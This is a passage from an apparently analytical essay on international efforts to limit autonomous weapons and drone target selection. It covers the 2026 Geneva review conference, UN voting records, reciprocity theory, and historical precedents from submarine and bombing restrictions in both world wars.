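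The ICRC regretted that bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people had been dropped from the final text. It still thought the report was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and its delegate said the group had fulfilled its mandate. Singapore disagreed about the timing, arguing that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out.

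### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the opening day. Russian objections to the rules of procedure later forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The conference never reviewed how well states were carrying out the existing convention.

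Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the website Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a less ambitious proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

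*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how that proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the proposal's main terms in brackets, which usually means the text is disputed. On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", and few people in the room seemed to know what that was. Supporters then dropped the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree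 to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The agreed mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. The mandate's wording does allow for one, but Løvold points out that it leaves Russia and the United States each with a veto over any binding text.

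Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" probably did not deserve so much argument, because any final text would have needed consensus and Russia could have blocked a treaty under either word. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because the experts can now do what the conference asked by producing a set of voluntary good practices.

States that want a treaty can also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of the 128 parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing written in August, counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, one more than the 65 needed. However, some of them may negotiate only if Russia and the United States take part. The campaign argues that the willing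 states should go ahead regardless. Their treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, so it would limit Ukraine's or Russia's army only if that country joined.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions are not binding, but no state can veto them, so the votes show positions that stay hidden in the Geneva talks, which work by consensus. The table gives votes in the full Assembly for 2023 to 2025. The 2026 vote is from October, in the First Committee, where members first vote on disarmament texts. "For or absent" means that a country neither opposed the text nor abstained.

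| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (committee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent | Not established |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Not established |
| United States | For or absent | For or absent | Against | Not established |
| Poland | For or absent | Abstained | Abstained | Not established |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent | Not established |
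| All states | 4 against, 11 abstained | 3 against, 15 abstained | 6 against, 7 abstained | 163 in favour |

The names for 2023 come from Human Rights Watch (2024), those for 2024 from Human Rights Watch's report on that year's vote, and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Where the table doesn't show whether a country voted for or was absent, it is much more likely to have voted for, because few countries miss these votes. Only nine of 193 did so in 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

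Russia has voted the same way throughout, while the United States began voting no in 2025, after a change of administration. That year the United States also went from supporting to opposing a separate resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The shift therefore seems to reflect a broader American position on AI rather than a change in what American drones can do.

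The abstentions of Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states in 2024 are harder to interpret. None of these countries gave up any weapon through its vote. Poland and the three Baltic states have also left the landmine treaty, which may suggest that countries threatened by Russia want to keep their options open. But the 2024 resolution also set up consultations outside the CCW, which took place in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* notes that the 2025 text ordered no further consultations and instead asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation". Ukraine and the Baltic states stopped abstaining that year, which would make sense if they had objected to a second forum and not to limits as such. Poland abstained again, so the forum does not explain its vote.

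### Restraint or weak software

A person still chooses the target in most attacks, even though no treaty requires it. This could be due to restraint, or to software that is not yet good enough to replace the person. At present, both explanations predict much the same behaviour. Observers could tell them apart only where letting the software choose would destroy more targets and the force still refuses to do so. Such a force accepts extra losses or missed targets by using the best permitted weapon instead of the best forbidden one.

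Weak software explains more of the evidence so far than restraint does. Ukrainian officers who kept the pilot in control said that pilots hit more, and Tsvok gave efficiency as the reason for not seeking full autonomy. When capable software became available, Russia sent it into a city and, by Fedorov's account, Ukraine tried it in Crimea. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that activists, who have an interest in publicising wide use, say drones that strike independently have appeared only in select instances. Restraint probably plays some part in Ukraine, where the ministry has a rule and some pilots want to keep the decision, but nothing comparable is visible in Russia.

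Interceptor drones are a poor test of restraint. The ministry still requires a person to verify the target, but an operator can pick out an incoming Shahed well before the interceptor reaches it, so the requirement does little to reduce the drones' effectiveness. UNITED24 Media gives success rates of up to 95 per cent for interceptors with AI assistance, without naming a source.

The places where a force lets software choose targets would be more informative. Vehicles are harder to recognise in a wood at the front than on an open road far behind it, but there are few civilians in the wood and more on the road.

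| Place | If restraint explains human approval | If weak software explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Wood at the front | Software may choose | A person chooses |
| Open road far behind the front | A person chooses | Software may choose |

The reported cases mostly fit the last column. The V2U, the Crimean tests and the Molniyas all involved targets well behind the front, often with civilians nearby. The main exception is the attack near Bakhmut. The pattern isn't conclusive, since a force might let software choose targets at long range because no pilot can control the drone at that distance.

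Military records could settle much of the question of why commanders leave a drone's autonomous search mode off. Suppose a brigade's drones have a working search mode, and jamming cuts the link before lock-on in 200 attacks a month. If the search mode would hit a military target in 5 per cent of those attacks, leaving it off loses the brigade 10 targets a month, and a commander might do so just to avoid hitting the wrong thing. If it would succeed in 40 per cent, leaving it off loses 80 targets, and only restraint or an enforced order would explain the decision. The brigade's flight logs would show how many attacks jamming cut off, and trials of the search mode would give an estimate of its success rate.

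Changes in the approval rule over time would also help show whether commanders are holding back. They are if they keep the rule after the software hits more targets than pilots do, but if they relax it each time recognition improves, it was only ever a response to bad software. Evidence of enforcement would help too, such as manufacturers delivering drones with the search mode locked or commanders punishing crews who unlock it.

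Even when a human approves a target, the approval may not mean much. Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the software. That is too sweeping for a pilot who finds a truck on the screen and marks it, but it may be fair for one who confirms targets the software has picked out. Records of how often operators reject proposed targets, and how many seconds they take to decide, would show which case is more common. An agreement that required traceability could oblige armies to keep such records, but the expert group left that requirement out of the text it adopted in September.

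## What keeps a limit in force when breaches cannot be seen

A brigade's flight logs could show whether its commander was keeping to a limit on autonomy, but the enemy cannot read them. Each government must therefore decide whether to keep its promise without knowing whether the other side is keeping its own. Scholars have offered four main explanations of why armies sometimes keep such promises: fear of retaliation, military culture, stigma and self-interest. Retaliation works only if somebody notices the breach, but the other three can restrain an army even when nobody outside it is watching.

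### Retaliation needs a line that both sides can see

Reciprocity means keeping a rule because the enemy keeps it, and threatening to stop if the enemy does. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining in war, used it to explain why European armies withheld gas in the Second World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed gas, but in his view the treaty only gave both sides an agreement they could choose to keep. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes the book at length.

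Schelling added that "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous", whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Enemies might have agreed to use gas only against soldiers, or only in defence. Some of these limits would have made sense, but two governments at war would have struggled to settle on the same one without negotiating.

For drones, the equivalent of "no gas" is a ban on all onboard guidance. A rule that allows guidance but requires a person to choose the target is closer to "some gas", because the two sides could disagree about what counts as choosing, as they might over the Zaporizhzhia petrol station. The full ban is clearer, but it would forbid software that both armies already use and value.

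James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, sets out a formal theory of reciprocity in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the draft of a later book. He describes a war as a series of battles in which a treaty rules out some ways of fighting. If either side uses a forbidden method, all of them become available again. A state weighs the better chance of winning the next battle against the extra losses the breach would bring. If neither army would gain from breaking the rule, it needs no enforcement. If only one would gain, that army will probably break the rule because the other has no matching threat. The threat of retaliation can hold both armies to the rule when each would gain from its own breaches but lose more from the enemy's.

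Retaliation also requires each side to know what the other has done. Morrow calls the difficulty of knowing this "noise". Early in 1942 Japan promised to apply, with some adaptations, the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, which it had never ratified. The camps were behind Japanese lines, so the Allies could not check, and Japan fell far short of its promise. Soldiers who break rules against orders add to the noise, because the enemy can't easily tell their acts from policy. A government that retaliates against every apparent breach may start a spiral of reprisals that neither side wants, but if it waits for proof it may deter nobody.

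Drones would produce many apparent breaches that no government had ordered. A crew could switch on a search mode without permission, and a tracker that jumped to the wrong vehicle would look to the other side like a machine choosing its own target.

### A worked illustration

The model below is an illustration, not a forecast. Reciprocity holds a limit when:

chance of being caught × cost of retaliation > cost of compliance

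The cost of compliance is what a force loses by keeping the rule, counted here in extra drones per hit.

A ban on all onboard guidance would make crews use more drones per hit. With hit rates of 15 per cent without the software and 75 per cent with it, in line with the CSIS interviews, a crew needs about 6.7 drones per hit without guidance and 1.3 with it, a difference of about 5.3. The higher rate probably overstates the software's effect, but even if guidance raised the rate only to 40 per cent, a crew obeying the ban would need 4.2 extra drones per hit.

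A ban on machine target selection is much less of a military disadvantage while pilots can lock on. They may still use terminal guidance, so they need only 1.3 drones per hit, and letting the software choose targets would save them time but few drones. The disadvantage appears when jamming breaks the link before lock-on. The next table assumes that a drone hits in 75 per cent of attacks in which the pilot locks on, and that a drone searching for its own target would hit a proper one in 40 per cent of the rest. The 40 per cent figure is a guess.

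| Attacks in which jamming prevents lock-on | Drones per hit if a person must choose | Drones per hit if software may search | Cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 50 per cent | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 80 per cent | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

Under heavy jamming, the narrower ban costs nearly as much as the ban on all guidance. If jamming prevents every lock-on, radio drones whose targets are chosen by a person never hit anything. Fibre-optic cable limits this cost for targets within its reach. At the prices used earlier, and if 60 per cent of drones with 20 kilometres of cable arrive, a hit by a cable drone costs about 625 dollars more than a hit by a searching drone. That difference is less than the price of two radio drones. Cable does not limit the cost for a target 200 kilometres away.

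Complying with the limit means using more drones per hit. To deter cheating, retaliation must raise the cheat's drones per hit by at least that increase divided by the chance of being caught.

| Chance of being caught | Ban on all guidance | Ban on machine selection, 20 per cent jammed | Ban on machine selection, 80 per cent jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5.9 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 11 | 0.4 | 9 |
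| 10 per cent | 53 | 2 | 45 |
| 1 per cent | 530 | 20 | 450 |

A ban on all guidance might be fairly easy to police, because soldiers who recover an intact drone can often see whether it carries a guidance module. Breaches of a ban on search modes would probably be caught very rarely, because a search mode is a setting in software.

The probability in the formula should also be lower than the chance of being accused, because an army that complies may be accused too. Suppose the enemy alleges a breach in 30 per cent of the months when an army is cheating and in 20 per cent of the months when it isn't. Cheating then adds only 10 percentage points to the risk of retaliation. If the enemy can't tell cheating from compliance at all, cheating adds nothing to that risk, however often the enemy makes accusations.

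Retaliation in kind also deters poorly when breaches are hard to detect. Suppose two equally equipped armies agree that people will keep choosing targets, and each responds to a breach it discovers by breaking the rule for just as long. If an army minds being hit twice as much as it values hitting the enemy, retaliation takes away twice what it gained by cheating, so the threat works only if the chance of being caught is above 50 per cent. If it minds being hit only 1.2 times as much, the chance must be above 83 per cent. These thresholds don't depend on how burdensome the rule is, so retaliation protects an easy rule no better than a hard one. A penalty from outside is different because it doesn't shrink along with the gain from cheating. Ukraine could lose allied money over a small breach, but no ally pays for Russia's drones on such terms.

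### What remains when nobody is watching

Some costs of breaking a rule fall on an army whether or not anyone finds out. Adding them to the model gives:

chance of being caught × cost of retaliation + costs that need no detection > cost of compliance

As the chance of being caught falls towards zero, so does the deterrent effect of retaliation. Any restraint would then have to come from self-interest, military culture and stigma, and under heavy jamming it would have to outweigh the 4.5 extra drones needed for every hit.

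Self-interest is the simplest reason to keep a limit when breaches cannot be seen. Both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles and ordinary pickups, so software that recognises Russian trucks may also match Ukrainian ones. If a search area contains eight Russian vehicles and two Ukrainian ones, and the software can't tell them apart, on average one strike in five will hit the crew's own side. A Ukrainian commander would keep the search mode off there even without a treaty. This is the case in Morrow's theory where neither side gains from a breach.

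An army's self-interested fear of hitting its own troops also disappears on a supply road 100 kilometres behind the enemy's front, where it has few or none. Most reported uses of machine selection have been in places like this. Better recognition would weaken that fear at the front as well, and the fear never protected the enemy's civilians.

Culture could restrain an army even where a breach would bring an advantage. Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* examines three kinds of attack that governments tried to limit during the Second World War: submarine attacks on civilian ships, bombing of civilian targets, and gas. The limits on submarines broke down soon after fighting began, and those on bombing lasted somewhat longer, but the main European enemies did not use gas against each other. His *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* notes that accidents happened in all three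 areas, and that some led to escalation while governments disregarded others.

Legro's explanation is organisational culture, meaning a military's settled beliefs about how it ought to fight. A service that regards a forbidden method as its natural way of fighting will press to use it and treat an accident as a reason to start, while one that regards the method as a distraction will let the accident pass. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, Legro argues that theories of bargaining between states had neglected where the states' aims come from. He tested his explanation on decisions about force in war, where most people would expect strategic calculation to leave the least room for culture.

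For drones, the relevant culture is that of the crews and their commanders. Some Ukrainian pilots want a person to make the final decision, and an army built around skilled pilots might resist handing it to software even when the software hit more targets. But guidance modules reduce the training a pilot needs, so there may be fewer skilled pilots, who have the most reason to defend the role. Commanders who judge crews mainly by the number of vehicles destroyed would also push toward software. A crew's or commander's attitudes can affect whether a limit holds even if the enemy can't see them, but the enemy can't rely on them for that reason.

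Stigma goes beyond one army's habits and makes a weapon shameful to use even where it would work and the enemy couldn't answer in kind. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald make this argument about gas and nuclear weapons in a chapter of Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996). Price has traced the stigma on gas partly to the 1899 ban on gas shells, which came before armies had used them. Tannenwald has argued that fear of retaliation alone can't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none.

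Machine selection of targets is harder to stigmatise than chemical or nuclear weapons, because anyone can recognise a gas cloud or a nuclear explosion, but the public cannot see a software setting. Secret use would still depend on the silence of programmers, crews and officers, and a strong stigma would raise the chance of being caught by making them more likely to talk.

How a government talks about a weapon gives some idea of how much stigma the weapon carries. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s while publicly denying it. Fedorov volunteered the news of the Crimean tests and stressed that they had killed no civilians, which suggests shame about killing civilians but little about letting software choose a fuel store as a target.

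Morrow points out that explanations from culture and stigma risk being circular. If a scholar infers a norm from an army's restraint, the norm can't then explain that restraint. Avoiding this requires evidence of the norm from before it was tested, such as training manuals or exercises. To learn whether Ukrainian or Russian drone forces have a culture of human control, researchers would have to examine such evidence now, while the software is still unreliable and restraint gives up little military advantage.

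### What statistics from past wars cover

Morrow tested his theory on the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He and his team divided each war into pairs of enemies and examined how each country treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, bombing, gas and conduct at sea. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. The team graded the severity and frequency of violations, and Morrow combined the grades into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent effectively none.

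Enemies tended to behave alike. In over 90 per cent of cases, the two countries were at the same level of compliance or one level apart, excluding declarations of war and pairs without real evidence for either side. That fits reciprocity, although enemies in a brutal war might also behave alike for other reasons. In a statistical model that allowed for the subject, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war, countries still answered violations with violations.

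Ratifying a treaty did little by itself. Where both enemies had ratified the latest treaty, 42 per cent of cases showed full compliance, compared with 39 per cent of other cases. But countries responded more strongly to each other's violations when both had ratified, and this was associated with somewhat better behaviour. Morrow's journal article on this research, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that democracies which ratify are more likely to comply, while ratification has no effect on other governments. The detailed figures here come from the 2009 draft, and the description of the finished book, *Order within Anarchy*, repeats the main findings.

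The subject made the most difference. The table shows the two enemies' combined scores, which can range from 2 for full compliance by both to 8 for the worst behaviour by both.

| Subject | Average combined score | Who can usually break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2.5 | Only troops whose commanders issue the weapon |
| Ceasefires | 3.3 | Local commanders |
| Bombing from the air | 3.4 | Pilots and their superiors |
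| Conduct at sea | 3.6 | Ship captains |
| Cultural property | 4.2 | Ordinary soldiers |
| Wounded | 4.2 | Ordinary soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | 4.6 | Ordinary soldiers |
| Civilians | 5.1 | Any armed soldier |

Rules held better when few people had the means to break them, as Morrow's argument about noise predicts. A ban on machine selection of targets could fall at either end of this table. It would resemble the rule on gas if manufacturers delivered drones with the search mode locked and only a headquarters could unlock it, and the rules on prisoners if any crew could turn it on.

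The evidence for clear lines is weaker than one would expect from the theory. Morrow concludes that states respond more strongly to clear violations, but his estimates show this only where at least one of the two enemies had not ratified the treaty. Where both had ratified, he found no difference, but only ten of those cases involved violations of disputed legality, so the test was unlikely to detect one.

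In Morrow's estimates, the daily risk of a first violation was highest at the start of a war and fell to less than half that level within a month. Morrow argues that a state that gains from breaking a rule has no reason to wait. When one side had already broken a rule, the other followed within five days in about five out of six cases, although the dates alone don't prove that it was retaliating. For drones, the risk may be greater when the software first becomes good enough to be worth using than at the start of a war.

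Morrow also looked for retaliation across subjects, such as mistreating civilians because the enemy had mistreated prisoners. He compared 28 pairings and found at least a weak statistical link in only five, two of them in the opposite direction to what retaliation would produce. Chance alone would produce about three links. If that pattern held for drones, a side would usually answer a forbidden drone with a forbidden drone of its own, and that kind of retaliation works only when breaches are likely to be detected.

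Even when states could see violations, they rarely kept a rule that their enemy was breaking. Morrow lists 16 cases in which one side largely kept a rule while its enemy committed serious violations. In about nine of them, the side that complied had little means to respond. In the other seven or so, it seems to have chosen restraint, and most of those cases concern wounded soldiers. Culture and stigma may still have kept some states from committing violations in the first place, but his method can't distinguish this from a lack of interest in committing them.

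In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than others did. This held for democracies and for wars in which both sides had joined the treaty.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Treatment of civilians also had the worst record in Morrow's data, and he found that signing a treaty had little effect by itself. He measured several subjects, while Valentino, Huth and Croco studied only the treatment of civilians, where soldiers have many opportunities to break the rules and victims have little power to retaliate. Civilians put at risk by breaches of a ban on machines selecting targets would also have little power to retaliate.

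There is also evidence that states break rules as obeying them becomes more burdensome. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that desperation to limit one's own heavy losses and the aim of annexing territory both made deliberate attacks on civilians more likely. Morrow's data give less support to desperation as a cause. Of the nine cases in which the first serious violation came after more than a year of war, only one involved an army that was clearly losing. The two studies measure different things, since an army can break a rule early in a small way and adopt a policy of killing civilians much later.

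None of these studies can show how states treat a rule whose breach nobody can detect, because their data include only recorded breaches. Morrow's team coded a country as fully compliant on gas when the specialist histories did not mention that country using it. This is reasonable for gas, since investigators have looked hard and the weapon causes distinctive injuries. For a software setting, the same method would count undetected breaches as compliance. If 40 of 100 armies secretly broke a ban on machine selection and outsiders caught one in ten of them, the data would count 96 armies as compliant.

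## Submarines and bombers: when enemy defences made the rules costly to obey

In both world wars, governments abandoned limits even though the enemy could see them doing it. One limit required submarines to see a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Another, a British policy early in the Second World War, ruled out indiscriminate bombing. In each case, enemy defences increased the military disadvantage of obeying the limit, as jamming does when it cuts off a drone before its pilot has marked a target. Legro attributes the collapse of such limits mainly to military culture, but defences did much to determine how large that disadvantage was.

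### What a submarine had to do before it sank a ship

Navies have long captured enemy trade at sea under cruiser rules. A warship signals a merchant ship to stop and sends a party across to inspect its papers and cargo. The warship may then capture the ship or, if it can't take the ship into port, sink it after removing the people on board. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, applied these rules to submarines. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and either land or another ship was close by.

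A submarine has no room for another ship's crew and few sailors to spare to sail a captured ship home. In 1932 an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, an American association of naval officers, described step by step how an attack under the rules would go. A merchant ship that saw a submarine on the horizon could escape, so the submarine had to approach underwater and surface nearby. It then had a few minutes to signal while keeping the ship within torpedo range. Even if the ship stopped and the search went smoothly, the submarine had nowhere safe to put the crew, so it could not legally sink the ship.

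The rule was much easier to follow near a coast in calm weather. In the first months of the First World War, German captains often surfaced, let the crew row away, and sank the ship with a deck gun or explosive charges. This saved torpedoes, which were expensive and which a submarine could carry only in small numbers. These captains gave up little by obeying the rule, like the Ukrainian pilots who kept control of their drones because they hit more targets that way.

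Britain responded by making it dangerous for submarines to surface. It put guns on merchant ships, and a single shell hole could prevent a submarine from diving. It also sent out decoys, later known as Q-ships, which looked like harmless steamers but had guns behind false panels. Part of a decoy's crew would row away, pretending to panic, to draw the submarine closer. Merchant ships also radioed their position when they met a submarine, which could bring warships before the search was over. A submarine could avoid most of these dangers by staying underwater and firing a torpedo without warning.

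Even a few decoys made it dangerous for a submarine to stop ships. As an invented example, suppose one in 50 of the ships a submarine stops is a decoy, and a decoy sinks the submarine one time in four. Each stop then carries a 0.5 per cent risk, and a submarine that stops 100 ships has a 39 per cent chance of being lost. Decoys actually sank only a dozen or so of the nearly 180 submarines Germany lost in the war, but every captain had to treat a small, slow steamer as a possible trap.

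### Germany's decisions of 1915 and 1917

In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, warning that its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships there and could not always protect the people on board. It called this a reprisal for the British blockade. On 7 May a German submarine torpedoed the liner Lusitania, killing nearly 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. After American protests, Germany restricted attacks on passenger liners. When another submarine torpedoed the French ferry Sussex in March 1916, the United States threatened to break off relations, and Germany promised to follow cruiser rules.

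Although Britain's countermeasures remained in place, the submarine rule came back into force for several months because a powerful neutral country could see the breaches and threatened to punish them.

Germany's limits on submarine warfare failed in January 1917. Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German naval staff, had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American troops could make a difference. The Kaiser approved unrestricted submarine warfare, meaning attacks on merchant ships without warning, from 1 February. The United States declared war on 6 April. In the interview *Joel Ira Holwitt on "Execute Against Japan"* (2009), the American naval historian and submarine officer gives the submarine campaign as the reason.

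German submarines sank a little over 300,000 tons a month in late 1916 while mostly following cruiser rules. In April 1917 they sank about 860,000. Some of the increase came from having more submarines at sea, so the difference overstates how much the rules had limited sinkings, but the effect was still large. The chance of being caught breaking the rules was close to 100 per cent, and German leaders thought the United States would probably enter the war. They broke the rules because they expected to win before the penalty took effect. They were wrong, since Britain began to sail merchant ships in escorted convoys and sinkings fell.

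### A treaty that made no allowance for the defences

After the First World War, governments wrote the old rule into new treaties. The Washington treaty of 1922 stated that when a submarine could not obey the rule, existing law "requires it to desist from attack", according to the ICRC's copy of the text, but the treaty never came into force. A defence lawyer at Nuremberg later pointed out that the 1930 treaty kept the rule but not the 1922 provision for prosecuting those who broke it, according to the trial record published by Harvard Law School. Five naval powers reaffirmed Article 22 of the 1930 treaty in the London Protocol of November 1936, and Germany joined them that month.

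The 1922 wording closely resembles the Pentagon's 2012 clause on drones that lose their link. Both require a force to give up the attack when the enemy's defence works.

The 1936 Protocol made no exception for ships that carried guns or reported submarines, and Britain was preparing to use both measures again. *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*, a French military history article published by Theatrum Belli, cites a 1938 British handbook that told merchant captains to report submarines. Britain was entitled to protect its ships in this way, but these defences would endanger any submarine that followed the rule Britain had accepted.

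Germany formally began the Second World War under the rules on submarine warfare. On the first day of its war with Britain, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, apparently after mistaking it for an armed cruiser. Germany denied responsibility, then lifted the restrictions in stages over the following months.

### The American order against Japan

The United States had gone to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare, but it adopted the same method about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, issued the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" (quoted in HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Holwitt's book).

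An order that quick must have required preparation. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits Holwitt with disproving the common view that Pearl Harbor alone caused the decision. Doughty (2016), who also reviewed the book, reports that officers at the Naval War College and experienced submariners had argued for unrestricted warfare months earlier. A scholarly review of *Execute Against Japan* traces the wider strategy to War Plan Orange, which the Navy began drafting in 1906 and which came to assume a long war of attrition at sea. Theatrum Belli reports that US Navy lawyers recognised that unrestricted submarine warfare would breach the 1936 Protocol and prepared justifications for it, including necessity and reprisal.

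The United States chose unrestricted submarine warfare mainly because Japan depended on imported oil and raw materials. Japan's defences can't explain the decision. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) reports that the Japanese navy neglected the protection of merchant ships and began systematic convoys only in March 1944, although American planners may have expected stronger defences. A submarine that had to find a safe place for each merchant crew could never have cut off Japan's imports. The rules were hard to obey largely because of the submarine itself and the job the Navy wanted it to do.

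The submarine campaign was decisive even though American torpedoes often failed until late 1943. By Holwitt's count, US submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships totalling nearly 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping and built more during it. After the surrender, the Japanese cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping was the greatest cause of defeat.

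Richard Voge, who commanded a submarine when the order came, wrote that the crews had expected to fight "an orthodox, an ethical war". Peacetime training had taught them caution, but the order overrode it in a day, and after Pearl Harbor most of them welcomed the order. Even if drone crews believe strongly in human control, their belief may matter little when a headquarters decides otherwise.

The Navy never replaced the old rule. Its manual, reissued in April 1944, still bound submarines to Article 22. Slade Cutter, a successful captain, sank three fishing boats in three days, and nobody on board survived. He asked his admiral what to do about such boats, and the admiral answered, "let your conscience be your guide". Cutter stopped sinking them, but some other captains continued.

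In January 1943, Dudley Morton, commanding the submarine Wahoo, sank the transport Buyo Maru and had his crew fire on its lifeboats and survivors. He reasoned that soldiers who reached land would fight again. Most of the dead were Indian prisoners of the Japanese. Holwitt gives the toll as 195 Indians and 87 Japanese, including people who died in the sinking, drowned or were killed when the two groups fought in the water. He calls the shooting a direct consequence of the decision to wage unrestricted war, though he accepts that Morton might have done it anyway, and few other captains did the same.

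An army that stopped requiring a person to mark each target would have a similar gap unless it had already written rules to replace that one. It could still limit drones to a search area marked by their crews, keep them out of towns or forbid attacks on people. Without such rules, each crew would decide for itself, as Cutter and Morton did.

### The Laconia and the judgment on Dönitz

On 12 September 1942 the German submarine U-156 torpedoed the British liner Laconia off West Africa. The ship carried about 2,700 people, including some 1,800 Italian prisoners of war. When the captain, Werner Hartenstein, found Italians in the water, he began a rescue, called other submarines to help and broadcast an offer not to attack ships that came to assist. On 16 September an American bomber attacked U-156 while it was displaying a red cross flag, with survivors on deck and lifeboats in tow. Hartenstein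 put the survivors back in the water or the boats and dived. Around 1,600 people died in all.

The next day Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, forbade his captains to rescue survivors. He had already given such an order in 1939, in War Order 154, as Old Magazine Articles notes, so the bombing confirmed an existing policy, although the incident is often told as the moment when German restraint ended. Aircraft had also extended the danger to submarines. In 1915 a submarine risked being shot at while it stopped a ship, but by 1942 it could be bombed in mid-ocean days after an attack, while rescuing survivors.

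At Nuremberg in 1946, the Allied court that tried Germany's leaders had to decide whether defences like these excused breaking the Protocol. The judges did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on British armed merchant ships, because Britain had given them guns, often sailed them under escort and used their radio reports to find submarines. They did find him guilty of sinking neutral ships without warning in zones Germany had declared. The Protocol made no exception for such zones, although the states that signed it had known about them from the First World War.

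Dönitz's lawyers argued that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The court accepted that this might be so but held that the Protocol still applied. A captain who couldn't rescue a crew couldn't sink the ship and had to let it "pass harmless before his periscope", according to the text of the judgment published by PHDN, a French history site.

The court then declined to base Dönitz's sentence on these breaches. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also cited the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who said the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison for other crimes. The law remained in force, but nobody was punished under it for submarine warfare alone.

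The rule is still in force, and the 1936 Protocol has 53 parties. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial statement of the law of naval war, keeps the rule but lists merchant ships that submarines may attack without warning, including those that sail under escort or carry weapons able to damage a warship. Holwitt doubts that a modern submarine captain would give up stealth to search other merchant ships. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, the US Navy's legal handbook describes this as one of the least developed areas of the law of armed conflict.

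### Bombers forced into the night

No treaty in force in 1939 specifically regulated bombing from the air, so the limits on it were policies, like today's American and Ukrainian limits on autonomy. On 1 September, President Roosevelt asked the warring states not to bomb civilians, and Britain agreed. The blog Weapons and Warfare attributes British restraint less to humanity than to the belief that Germany could drop a greater weight of bombs. Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, argues that Hitler had no moral scruples about bombing cities. He was saving the attack for an enemy already close to defeat, and until mid-1940 he lacked good bases for bombing Britain.

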